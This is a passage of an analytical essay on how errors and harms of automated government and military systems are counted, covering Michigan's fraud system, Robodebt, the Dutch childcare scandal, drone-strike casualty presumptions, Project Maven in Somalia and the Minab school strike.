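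In February 2016, Michigan's state auditor reported that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The agency then re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of the cases it re-examined, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from this review, which covered fewer than half of the flagged cases.

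The full results are in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Unappealed fraud findings | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

SBAM, a small-business association in the state, puts the number of reversed findings at 43,928, or 70% of the 62,784 unappealed cases. That is more than twice the 20,965 from the first review.

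The same agency report mentions 4,955 further cases that appeals had resolved, so only about 7% of all findings went to appeal, close to the 8% in the invented example. Suppose the auditor's figures hold for all of those appeals, so that 92% failed to confirm fraud. Dividing the successful appeals by all findings, as the invented agency did, would give an error rate of 7%, while applying the appeal result to all findings would give 92%. Combining the appeals with the results of the full review gives about 72%.

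Many claimants probably did not appeal because they did not know about the accusation in time. Associated Press (2017) describes a class action alleging that the software sent questions to online accounts that claimants never looked at, then ruled against them. Open Minds reports that the state auditor found the agency's 2014 notices inadequate, which meant people could not appeal on time.

The error rate also depends on what counts as "wrong". The agency reversed a finding if it saw no attempt at fraud, but it said that in most of the reversals the claimant had still received benefits without being entitled to them. An interim report on the cases with staff involvement, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), traces 72% of the reversals to a single practice. The agency had used simple arithmetic,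 not machine learning, to average wages over a whole quarter, which could make it look as if people had worked in weeks when they had not. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often failed to do. Some of the reversed findings may therefore have been true.

The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate. The program sent them some cases and decided the others itself, and the two groups may have differed from the start. To measure the investigators' effect, the agency would have had to refer cases to them at random.

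### Australia: cancelling every debt that used one rule

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, also relied on averaging. Officials compared the income people had reported with the income in their tax records, averaged over time. If a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then claimed benefits while out of work for the other half, averaging would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and concealed it while claiming. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called the method "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence, in the preface to its report (reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Like Michigan's practice, the method was a simple rule with no machine learning.

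Appeals exposed the flaw, but each one corrected a single debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly struck down averaging while the scheme continued. Many people never reached a tribunal. Some letters did not explain how the debt had arisen, and for certain periods they gave no phone number. The welfare agency sometimes refused to review a debt without old payslips or bank statements. Disability or distress kept others from responding at all.

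In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it decided to reduce to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. Officials could do this without checking each debt because they knew which rule had produced the debts. If a machine learning system had raised them, they might not have come from a single rule, and someone would have had to examine the cases.

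The number of victims depends on who is counted as one. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. Part of the difference may be the almost 200,000 people who, The New Daily (2023) reported, had spent years fighting to clear debts they did not owe. These totals count people affected by an unlawful method, some of whom may have owed something, so none of them is an error rate in Michigan's sense.

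The official dollar figure for the harm also rose. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. Press reports of A$1.2 billion for the same settlement evidently include refunds and cancelled debts. SBS reports that the royal commission later uncovered information that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account. The claimants' lawyers appealed, and on 23 June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The two settlements total A$587 million, more than five times the original figure.

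Even this money will reach only class action members who registered by 15 May 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. This is 29% of the 433,000 people with illegitimate debts, although some of those people may not have been eligible.

### The Netherlands: too few victims, or too many?

In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, the tax authority wrongly labelled parents as fraudsters, stopped their benefit and demanded large sums back. When the government decided in 2020 to compensate them, it expected several thousand victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The Dutch magazine LINDA. reported that 25,946 people had applied by an early deadline. Officials accepted almost 15,500 of them after a light check and provisionally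 rejected about 9,500.

The number of applications rose from 31,325 in April 2021 to 69,577 by the end of 2025. By then officials had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026).

The report also gives a rare measure of how many victims a quick check can miss. After the quick check, officials offered parents a full assessment, which allowed more time and let them tell their own story. It identified about 14,740 victims whom the quick check had missed, a third of all those found. Another 5,286 parents or other applicants gave up the full assessment after failing the quick check, so nobody knows how many of them were victims. If all of them were, the total would be about 49,000, not counting parents who never applied.

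Many parents had little chance to object when their benefit stopped. The tax authority could cut it to zero if they failed to answer written requests for information. Some parents said they had never received a request, and others said they had replied. Two fixed rules decided who got these letters, according to Auditdienst Rijk's *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026), a study by the government's auditors. The authority sent one if a childcare provider had supplied no data, or if the provider's figures differed from the parent's by more than a set amount. The mass mailing therefore did not use machine learning either. The study did not cover the authority's individual investigations of parents, so it does not show how officials chose whom to investigate.

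The letters are now central to a dispute over whether the official count is too high. Seven sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 compensated parents were not victims, NL Times reports. Officials had compensated these parents on the ground that the authority cut off their benefit without proper warning, but the sources said many had been sent letters. Parents also had a financial incentive to apply, because every recognised parent receives at least €30,000.

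The auditors looked up 130 compensated parents in a database of the mailings. They found records of a request to all 130 and a reminder to 129. Six of the parents had received compensation because they said they had replied, but the auditors found no reply from those six within the deadline. However, the database holds only the dates of the letters and omits late replies. The auditors drew no conclusion about how many parents were entitled to compensation.

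In a 2026 letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*), the minister in charge called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that a record that the authority sent a letter does not show whether or how the parent responded. She said the only way to identify these parents was to repeat the full assessments, including the interviews. She refused to do that because it would cause great unrest and the government had promised not to reopen cases.

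She is right that deciding each parent's case would mean reassessing everyone, but a random sample is enough to estimate the share who were not victims. A sample of 400 would give that share to within about five percentage points, and the government could promise that nobody in the sample would have to repay anything. Those 400 families would still bear the real burden of going through their story again. The assessors would also have to agree beforehand whether a letter that the authority sent, but the parent may never have received, counts as a fair warning.

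### Do reviews after a scandal exaggerate?

Defenders of an automated system can object that politicians order reviews when complaints are loudest, and that reviewers start with the worst cases. Michigan's figures give this some support. If the 22,427 cases in the first review were all among the 40,195 that the computer decided alone, the reversal rate among the remaining 17,768 was about 74%, compared with 93% in the first review. Applying the first review's rate to every fraud finding would have overstated the problem considerably.

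But the objection does not explain the 70% figure, because the agency reviewed every unappealed finding from the period. At most, the figure may reflect two years that were worse than others.

Lenient reviewing is a more serious possibility. After a scandal, officials have good reasons to give people the benefit of the doubt. Michigan reversed findings when employers did not reply, Australia cancelled debts without asking whether any money was owed, and the Dutch government chose to believe parents who said they had received no letter. These may be fair ways to treat people the state has wronged, but they probably overcount errors.

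A random audit removes doubt about how the reviewers chose their cases, especially if the agency runs it routinely, before anyone has complained. It addresses leniency only if the auditors fix their standard of proof in advance and separately report the cases they cannot decide. Suppose that of the 300 penalties in the invented audit, 60 were clearly wrong and 45 could not be settled because the payroll records were gone. The error rate for all 10,000 penalties would lie between 22% and 36%, before allowing for sampling error.

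## Who decides after a strike whether the dead count as mistakes?

The military that carried out an airstrike usually makes the official ruling on whether the dead were fighters or civilians. Those with most reason to dispute the decision to strike are often dead, whereas people who wrongly lose a benefit can at least appeal. The military's ruling, a post-hoc attribution of who the victims were, rests on a presumption when nobody can identify them. Changing that presumption can move the published share of civilians among the dead from 10% to 80% without any change in the evidence.

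### Attacks on people without names

Much of the public argument about such presumptions began with American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In a signature strike, the attackers do not know who their target is and choose people whose behaviour matches a pattern, or signature, that they associate with militants. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) gives the example of young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp. AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence, objects that these strikes kill people for what they might do later. Lavender also inferred membership from behaviour, but it attached each inference to a name that somebody could check afterwards, whereas a signature strike may leave no name.

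In May 2012 the New York Times, citing several administration officials, reported that the Obama administration's method of counting the dead "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence cleared them after their deaths (quoted by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation). The Times said this rule had allowed Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, to claim in June 2011 that there had not been "a single collateral death" for nearly a year. Some officials disliked the method, and one complained to the newspaper that "they count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are" (reprinted in The Intercept, 2014).

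The Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, notes that military doctrine does not define "military-age male", and that in parts of Afghanistan soldiers could require a biometric scan of any male between 15 and 70. *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, a doctoral thesis (Shoker, 2018), found that the term covers all boys and men from the age of sixteen, including civilians. If a signature strike hits a group of unnamed men and the rule then classes them as combatants, hardly any of the dead will be counted as civilians.

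In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence denied that the US government deemed all military-age males near a target to be combatants. The director also reported 64 to 116 non-combatant deaths in 473 strikes outside the main war zones from 2009 to 2015, while outside groups' estimates ran from about 200 to about 900. The denial excludes an automatic rule, but both it and the Times report are consistent with a strong presumption that such men were combatants, with occasional exceptions. In 2012 officials had defended something like that presumption as simple logic, saying that people found with a senior militant, or in an area of known terrorist activity, are probably up to no good.

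### Ten dead, counted three ways

Suppose a strike kills ten people: two known fighters, one child and seven men whom nobody can identify.

| Presumption about the seven men | Fighters | Civilians | Unknown | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters unless someone clears them | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Civilians unless someone shows they fought | 2 | 8 | 0 | 80% |
| None | 2 | 1 | 7 | 10% to 80% |

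If k of the seven unidentified dead were fighters, the true civilian share is (8 − k)/10. The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of the dead are unidentified, just as the range for the benefit penalties was as wide as the share that nobody had checked. Presuming that all seven were fighters, or that all seven were civilians, is not a way of estimating k. An army that reports one civilian death and a campaigner who reports eight may agree on every fact about the strike and differ only in what they presume about the unidentified dead.

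Presuming that men killed in a strike were fighters also affects how accurate a targeting system appears. If software picked out seven men because of how they behaved, and all seven were farmers, the presumption would count seven misidentifications as successes. An army that graded the software on its strike records would find almost no false positives among men. If it also trained the software on those records, the software would learn to classify men who behave like these farmers as militants.

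Later intelligence can correct the record, but someone has to look for it, and an army has little reason to investigate a dead man it has already classed as an enemy. In practice, corrections tend to depend on relatives who can reach a journalist or an investigator.

### The rule of doubt

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires armies to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but a law journal article quoted by The Intercept (2015) describes the provision as generally reflecting customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the treaty. The article criticised the Pentagon's law of war manual for rejecting the presumption, although the manual did forbid attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Since a 2023 revision, the manual has directed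 commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Article 50(1) is a rule about how to treat people, and it is a poor way to estimate how many of the dead were civilians. Applying it to the ten dead gives eight civilians, which is probably too many if the seven men were carrying rifles in a militant camp. A commander needs a rule for doubtful cases because he has to attack or hold back, but whoever compiles the casualty figures can record those cases as "unknown".

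But the legal rule does affect the count. If a commander had to treat the seven men as civilians before the strike, the army should have new evidence before it records them as fighters afterwards, because their deaths don't show that they were fighters.

### Somalia: from zero to six

Somalia has the longest public dispute of this kind. In March 2019 the human rights group Amnesty International reported that five American strikes in 2017 and 2018 had killed 14 civilians. US Africa Command, which runs the air campaign, maintained that it had killed no civilians. Amnesty's researchers interviewed witnesses and relatives, and compared their accounts with satellite images, photographs of the dead and fragments of munitions. Amnesty's Brian Castner acknowledged to Democracy Now!, an American news programme, that the work was slow because the militant group al-Shabaab controlled much of the area.

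All five strikes took place in a small part of the country, as The Nation's *Death From Above* notes, so the 14 deaths are not an estimate for Somalia as a whole. Amnesty also chose strikes about which it had received reports of harm, so its average of nearly three deaths per strike is not a reliable basis for estimating deaths from other strikes. The five cases could still test AFRICOM's count of zero civilian deaths, since a single well-documented civilian death would refute it.

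AFRICOM soon abandoned the zero. In April 2019 it acknowledged that a strike in another part of Somalia a year earlier had killed a woman and a child. The two had been on their way to visit the woman's brother, and the Pulitzer Center (2023), which funds journalism, carried an article based on the Pentagon's internal investigation of their deaths. Further admissions followed slowly, while the independent counts grew:

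| As of | Civilian deaths AFRICOM admits | Airwars' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 2 | 71–139 |
| 2025 | 5 | 91–167 |
| June 2026 | 6 | up to 170 |

Airwars, a British group, collects reports of civilian harm from airstrikes. The first row comes from The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), the second from Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, and the third from Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic report on a Guardian investigation. Common Dreams (2020) reported that Amnesty's own total had reached 21 deaths in nine strikes by July 2020.

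Some of AFRICOM's internal assessments show how it excludes people from its count of civilian deaths. The Intercept (2019) describes one that used unspecified "circumstantial factors" to associate the dead with al-Shabaab. Another man who was killed apparently lacked even that association, but AFRICOM still classed him as a terrorist without giving a reason.

Local sources in Somalia alleged 244 to 407 civilian deaths in 99 incidents. Airwars' headline range of 91 to 167 deaths covers only the 37 incidents that AFRICOM had confirmed or that Airwars graded "fair", which generally requires at least two credible sources. The range therefore leaves out about three-fifths of the alleged deaths.

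The lower estimate of 91 dead includes 25 children and 14 women. The other 52 or so are men, or people whose age and sex the reports did not give. Under the rule the Times described, the men among them would count as combatants unless somebody cleared them, which could remove more than half of the deaths from the estimate.

The civilian death count depends even more on whether the people reported as militants were militants. Airwars lists 3,192 to 4,877 militants reportedly killed in the same campaign. If one in ten of the lower figure was a civilian, that would add 319 civilian deaths, more than three times Airwars' own minimum count of civilian deaths. The militant labels usually come from official announcements, and few outsiders have tried to check them.

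### How much proof a death requires

AFRICOM accepts responsibility for a death only if the evidence shows that one of its strikes more likely than not caused it, a standard called the preponderance of evidence. The Guardian reported that American strikes on the town of Jamaame in southern Somalia on 15 November 2025 killed 12 civilians, eight of them children, citing witness accounts, videos and X-rays of shrapnel wounds. AFRICOM confirmed that it had struck the area on 14 and 15 November. But in October 2026 it said that the reports of 10 to 12 deaths did not meet its standard, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. AFRICOM did not disclose whether it had interviewed any relatives or hospital staff.

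This standard may be fair for deciding blame in a single case, but it produces misleading totals. Suppose there are ten incidents, and in each the evidence gives a 40% chance that an American strike killed four civilians. The best estimate is 16 deaths, but none meets the standard, so the official count is zero. If the chance were 60%, the best estimate would be 24 and the official count 40. The official count can therefore be too high or too low. It is too low where evidence is thin, as is likely in territory that investigators cannot safely visit.

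### What officials know that others do not

There is a serious case for the official figures. Al-Shabaab's fighters do not wear uniforms, and their families may call them farmers out of loyalty, fear or ignorance. Armed groups also have an interest in inflating counts of civilian deaths, and the 2016 statement by the Director of National Intelligence warned that militants plant false reports in local media. It also noted that the government has intelligence that outside groups lack. A drone crew may have watched a man for days, and analysts may have recordings of his calls. This evidence could show that he was a fighter even if his neighbours honestly described him as a shopkeeper.

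Outside counts may also leave the cause of death unclear. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths around Jamaame, but its figure covers 16 to 18 November and includes deaths from both ground fighting and airstrikes, so it cannot show who killed each person.

These points justify wide ranges for the outside estimates. They do not by themselves make the official figure more accurate, because a military's information improves its count only if the military uses it. Airwars argues that armed forces rarely track the effects of their own attacks and do it poorly when they try. According to an article carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, a man who had followed a mission against al-Shabaab on live video said his unit knew it had killed civilians. He expected an investigation, but "nothing came of it". An official review can also suffer from incorporation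 bias, because the secret intelligence it relies on may be what led the military to the wrong person.

The Civilian Casualty Files, which the New York Times published in December 2021, allow a partial check because they are the military's own records. Times reporter Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of alleged civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, then visited many of the strike sites and interviewed survivors. Of the cases it accepted as credible, the military attributed only 4% to misidentification, meaning that the attackers took civilians for fighters. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilians killed or injured.

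The Times did not choose its sites at random, so 17% is not an estimate for the whole air war. But the difference is in the direction one would expect, because a military can see on its own video that a bystander walked into the blast, but it usually needs information from the ground to learn that the target himself was a civilian. Airwars puts civilian deaths in the same war at 8,300 or more, compared with the 1,417 that the American-led coalition has admitted.

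### A list of named fighters

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad by name. As of May 2025 it marked about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry put the total death toll at about 53,000 at that time. Named fighters therefore made up about 17% of the dead, and the reporters concluded that about 83% were civilians.

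Israeli officials had publicly claimed to have killed about 20,000 fighters, which would make the civilian share of deaths 62%. That claim exceeds the number of deaths recorded against names on the army's list by some 11,000. One intelligence source told the reporters that Palestinians were promoted to the rank of terrorist after they died. The Israel Defense Forces called the published figures incorrect and said they did not reflect the data in its systems.

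The 83% figure also relies on a presumption, the opposite of the one in the American rule, since it counts as civilians everyone the database does not mark as a dead fighter. The figure is probably too high, as the reporters partly acknowledged. An army cannot name every fighter it kills, and some people fought without belonging to either group. Other errors would lower the figure, because the health ministry's total left out bodies still under the rubble and the database could include people whom Israeli intelligence had wrongly classed as members.

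Even so, a list of names is much better evidence than a running total such as 20,000, because someone can look up a name and find out that the man is alive, that he was a baker, or that two brigades have claimed him.

### What happened when the rules tightened

Counting errors matter less in a comparison of two periods if the errors stay the same across both. Raman and colleagues needed to assume roughly this when they studied Obama's "near certainty" standard for drone strikes outside declared war zones. Under the earlier, looser standard, officials could approve strikes that they expected to kill some civilians. The new one required near certainty that they had identified the target and that no civilian would die. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

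Obama announced the policy in May 2013, but officials who had carried it out told the researchers that it took effect about two years earlier. A statistical search for sudden changes in the casualty data also pointed to July 2011. The researchers used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of strikes in Pakistan, taking the midpoint wherever the sources gave a range. The fall was steep:

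| Pakistan | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 90 |
| All deaths | 2,256 | 1,014 |
| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |

The researchers used a method called regression discontinuity to separate the policy's effect from trends already under way. They fitted one line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, then measured the jump between the lines at July 2011. Their main estimate was about 12 fewer civilian deaths a month. When they used four years of data on each side instead of 22 months, the estimate fell to between eight and ten. Under their more cautious calculations, neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level (the p-values were 0.07 and 0.14), and they found no clear break when they examined strikes one by one. Civilian deaths certainly fell a great deal, but it is less certain how much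 of the fall came from the policy.

Another difficulty is how the data classify the dead. The study measures a strike's "precision" as the share of the dead whom the sources did not report as civilians, and describes those people as the intended targets. Average precision rose from 69% to 95%. In the example of the ten dead, a strike would score 90% if news reports called the seven unknown men militants, even if all seven were farmers. The Intercept complained in 2014 that news outlets were still calling unidentified people militants. In this way, a government's presumption can pass from an anonymous official to a newspaper and then into an independent database.

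After July 2011 the data contain 924 deaths not reported as civilian. For civilian deaths to have continued at 11.9 a month, about 540 of those people, or nearly 60%, would have to be uncounted civilians, and the earlier figures would have to contain no uncounted civilians. Errors that large and one-sided are unlikely, so misclassification probably did not create the fall in civilian deaths, though it could easily make the 95% precision figure too high.

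### Somalia after the rules loosened and Maven arrived

In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia by designating parts of the country an area of active hostilities, which removed the near-certainty standard there. Commanders could then strike anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, whether or not the person threatened the United States, and fewer agencies vetted each attack. In December 2017 the military introduced Project Maven's image-recognition software at a Somali airbase used by US special forces.

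Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study published by Airwars and the Intercept, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the figures:

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
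| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise to 0.52 per strike, but the evidence for that rise is weak. If about 9 of the earlier strikes and 31 of the later ones harmed civilians, chance alone would produce a difference in deaths per strike at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

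The rise cannot be attributed to AI alone, because the rules for choosing targets had loosened at about the same time. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges these other causes. The looser rules had also applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so the study compares two years in which the rules loosened partway through with two years in which they were loose throughout. Outside monitoring may also have improved, since Amnesty's first report on these strikes appeared in 2019.

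Maven could still have contributed. It was partly meant to find more targets faster, so if it worked, strikes would probably increase. According to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the first Maven models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

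The study's conclusion is narrower than its headline figures suggest. It found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software, replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A count of all strikes cannot settle the disagreement. It would help to compare March to December 2017, when the looser rules applied without Maven, with the months that followed, though the number of strikes would be small. Comparing strikes that used Maven with those that did not would be better, but the Pentagon keeps that information classified.

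Manson's book made public Maven's part in one strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and their friend Barakat lost his right arm. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

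The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated the case, but never released the results. If Barakat is telling the truth, the attack killed two civilians and maimed a third, yet neither the military's count of civilian harm nor a test of Maven's accuracy would show an error. The military left the men out of its count because it did not accept that they were civilians, and the test would score the detection as correct because there was a vehicle on the road.

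## When is a harm put down to the AI system, and when to a person or to bad data?

A count of AI harms may leave out deaths from a strike even when everybody agrees that the victims were civilians, because whoever keeps the count has to decide what caused the deaths. AI systems usually work alongside people and use data that people collected, so a harm can nearly always be blamed on a person or on the data instead.

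### Three tests of cause

Under the strictest test, an AI system caused a harm only if it was the sole cause. Lawyers more often use a "but-for" test, under which the system was a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The loosest test requires only that the system contributed to the harm.

Suppose police wrongly arrest 100 people after facial recognition software matches their faces to images of suspects. In 60 cases, the match was the only evidence. In the other 40, a witness had already named the person, and the police would have made the arrest anyway. Under the sole-cause test, none of the arrests counts as an AI harm, because an officer made every arrest. Under the but-for test, 60 count, and under the contribution test, all 100 count if the officers relied on the match each time.

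The but-for test is known to fail when either of two causes would have been enough alone. If two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed, neither passes the test, because the house would have burned without it. Legal scholars such as Richard Wright avoid this by counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the harm, which gives "contributed" a reasonably precise meaning. Under this definition, each fire is a cause. So is a face match that was enough for an arrest when combined with an officer willing to act on it, even if the witness's account would also have been enough.

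### "Directly or indirectly leads to"

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident also uses the phrase "directly or indirectly leads to", but applies it to the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems.

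Both definitions include the word "indirectly", which rules out the sole-cause test. They don't specify whether the but-for test or the contribution test applies, because "leads to" could fit either.

The OECD's inclusion of "use" matters when software works as designed on bad data. A program that gives high priority to a wrongly labelled building has not necessarily malfunctioned, but somebody has used it. The EU definition might also cover this case, because "incident" is broader than "malfunctioning" and the Act does not define "incident" separately. However, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover an airstrike that relied on such a system, whatever the cause.

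### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Within a week an initial US military inquiry had found that American forces were likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, recount. The published death tolls differ:

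| Source of the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |
| UN communication, July | at least 168 | not given |
| OECD's incident monitor, March | over 175 | not given |

*Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's figure, which also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives both UN figures and notes that the 168 reflected information the UN had received and was not a final count. The two lower figures come with the most detail and differ by only one death, so they are probably closest to the truth.

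The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times reported that Amnesty International had analyzed satellite images and found that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. But the main US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to that database. The note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

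The targeting process used Maven, which by 2026 meant the Maven Smart System, a Palantir planning platform that combines satellite images with other intelligence and can suggest and rank targets. The platform includes Claude, Anthropic's language model. Reports disagree about how much Claude did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in target selection.

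### Who or what was to blame?

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed the analysts who compiled and checked the target list. They said the compound had probably been on a list that the US had built up over decades, and that the analysts failed to recognise changes in the satellite images and missed public information about the school. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

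According to the Hindustan Times, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed faulty intelligence, dated images, cuts in civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to check targets. EconoTimes reports that, in Bloomberg's account, the sites Maven recommended for attack included the school's.

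Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the attack, though, the company built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed.

Bloomberg's sources deserve more weight than Albergotti's on what the military found, because they took part in the investigation and his article appeared less than three weeks after the strike. But both groups are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the investigation. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, although a Pentagon official described it as ongoing. On 22 November, after the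 3 November midterms, the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to reporting in The Atlantic relayed by the Russian news site 72news.ru.

### Minab under the three tests

Under the sole-cause test, Minab does not count as an AI harm by anyone's account. The database entry was wrong before Maven processed it, and people approved the target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, and no published report contradicts him. But the analysts, the database and the commander were not sole causes either, so applying the test to every cause would mean that nobody and nothing caused the deaths.

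The but-for test requires a guess about how the war would have begun without Maven. If the compound had been on the target list for years, planners might have attacked it anyway. But American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners working by hand would probably have managed fewer. If they had prepared 300, chosen at random from the 1,000, the school would have had a 70% chance of escaping attack that day. The actual chance would probably have been lower, because planners would not have chosen at random and a naval compound is an obvious early target.

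The answer also depends on which harm is meant. Without Maven, the missiles might have hit the same building a week later, after the war had closed the school. In that case, Maven would be a but-for cause of the children's deaths but not of the building's destruction.

Maven may also have served as a check on the intelligence. If it had flagged the entry as outdated and someone had acted on the warning, the strike would not have happened. The same is true of the image analysts, the lawyers and every other reviewer, so several failed safeguards can each pass the but-for test for the same harm.

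Whether the lack of a warning from Maven counts as a failure depends on whether the system was meant to check the intelligence. Some staff apparently thought it was, while Palantir says it was not. Palantir can be right about what Maven was meant to do even if staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

On the contribution test, the answer is fairly clear:

| Test | If former officials are right | If Bloomberg's sources are right |
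|---|---|---|
| Sole cause | No | No |
| But-for | Probably not | Possibly |
| Contributed | Only if the decision relied on Maven's output | Yes |

Public databases have used something like the loosest test. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) describes humans as making the final decisions, but classifies the event as an AI incident because AI "directly contributes to the harm" by accelerating and informing those decisions. A second entry, OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), covers the first day's airstrikes, including the school, and describes the harm as "caused by the use of an AI system". Software wrote both explanations from news articles, and the OECD warns that they do not represent its official views. Because both entries cover the school, a simple count of the monitor's entries could include it twice.

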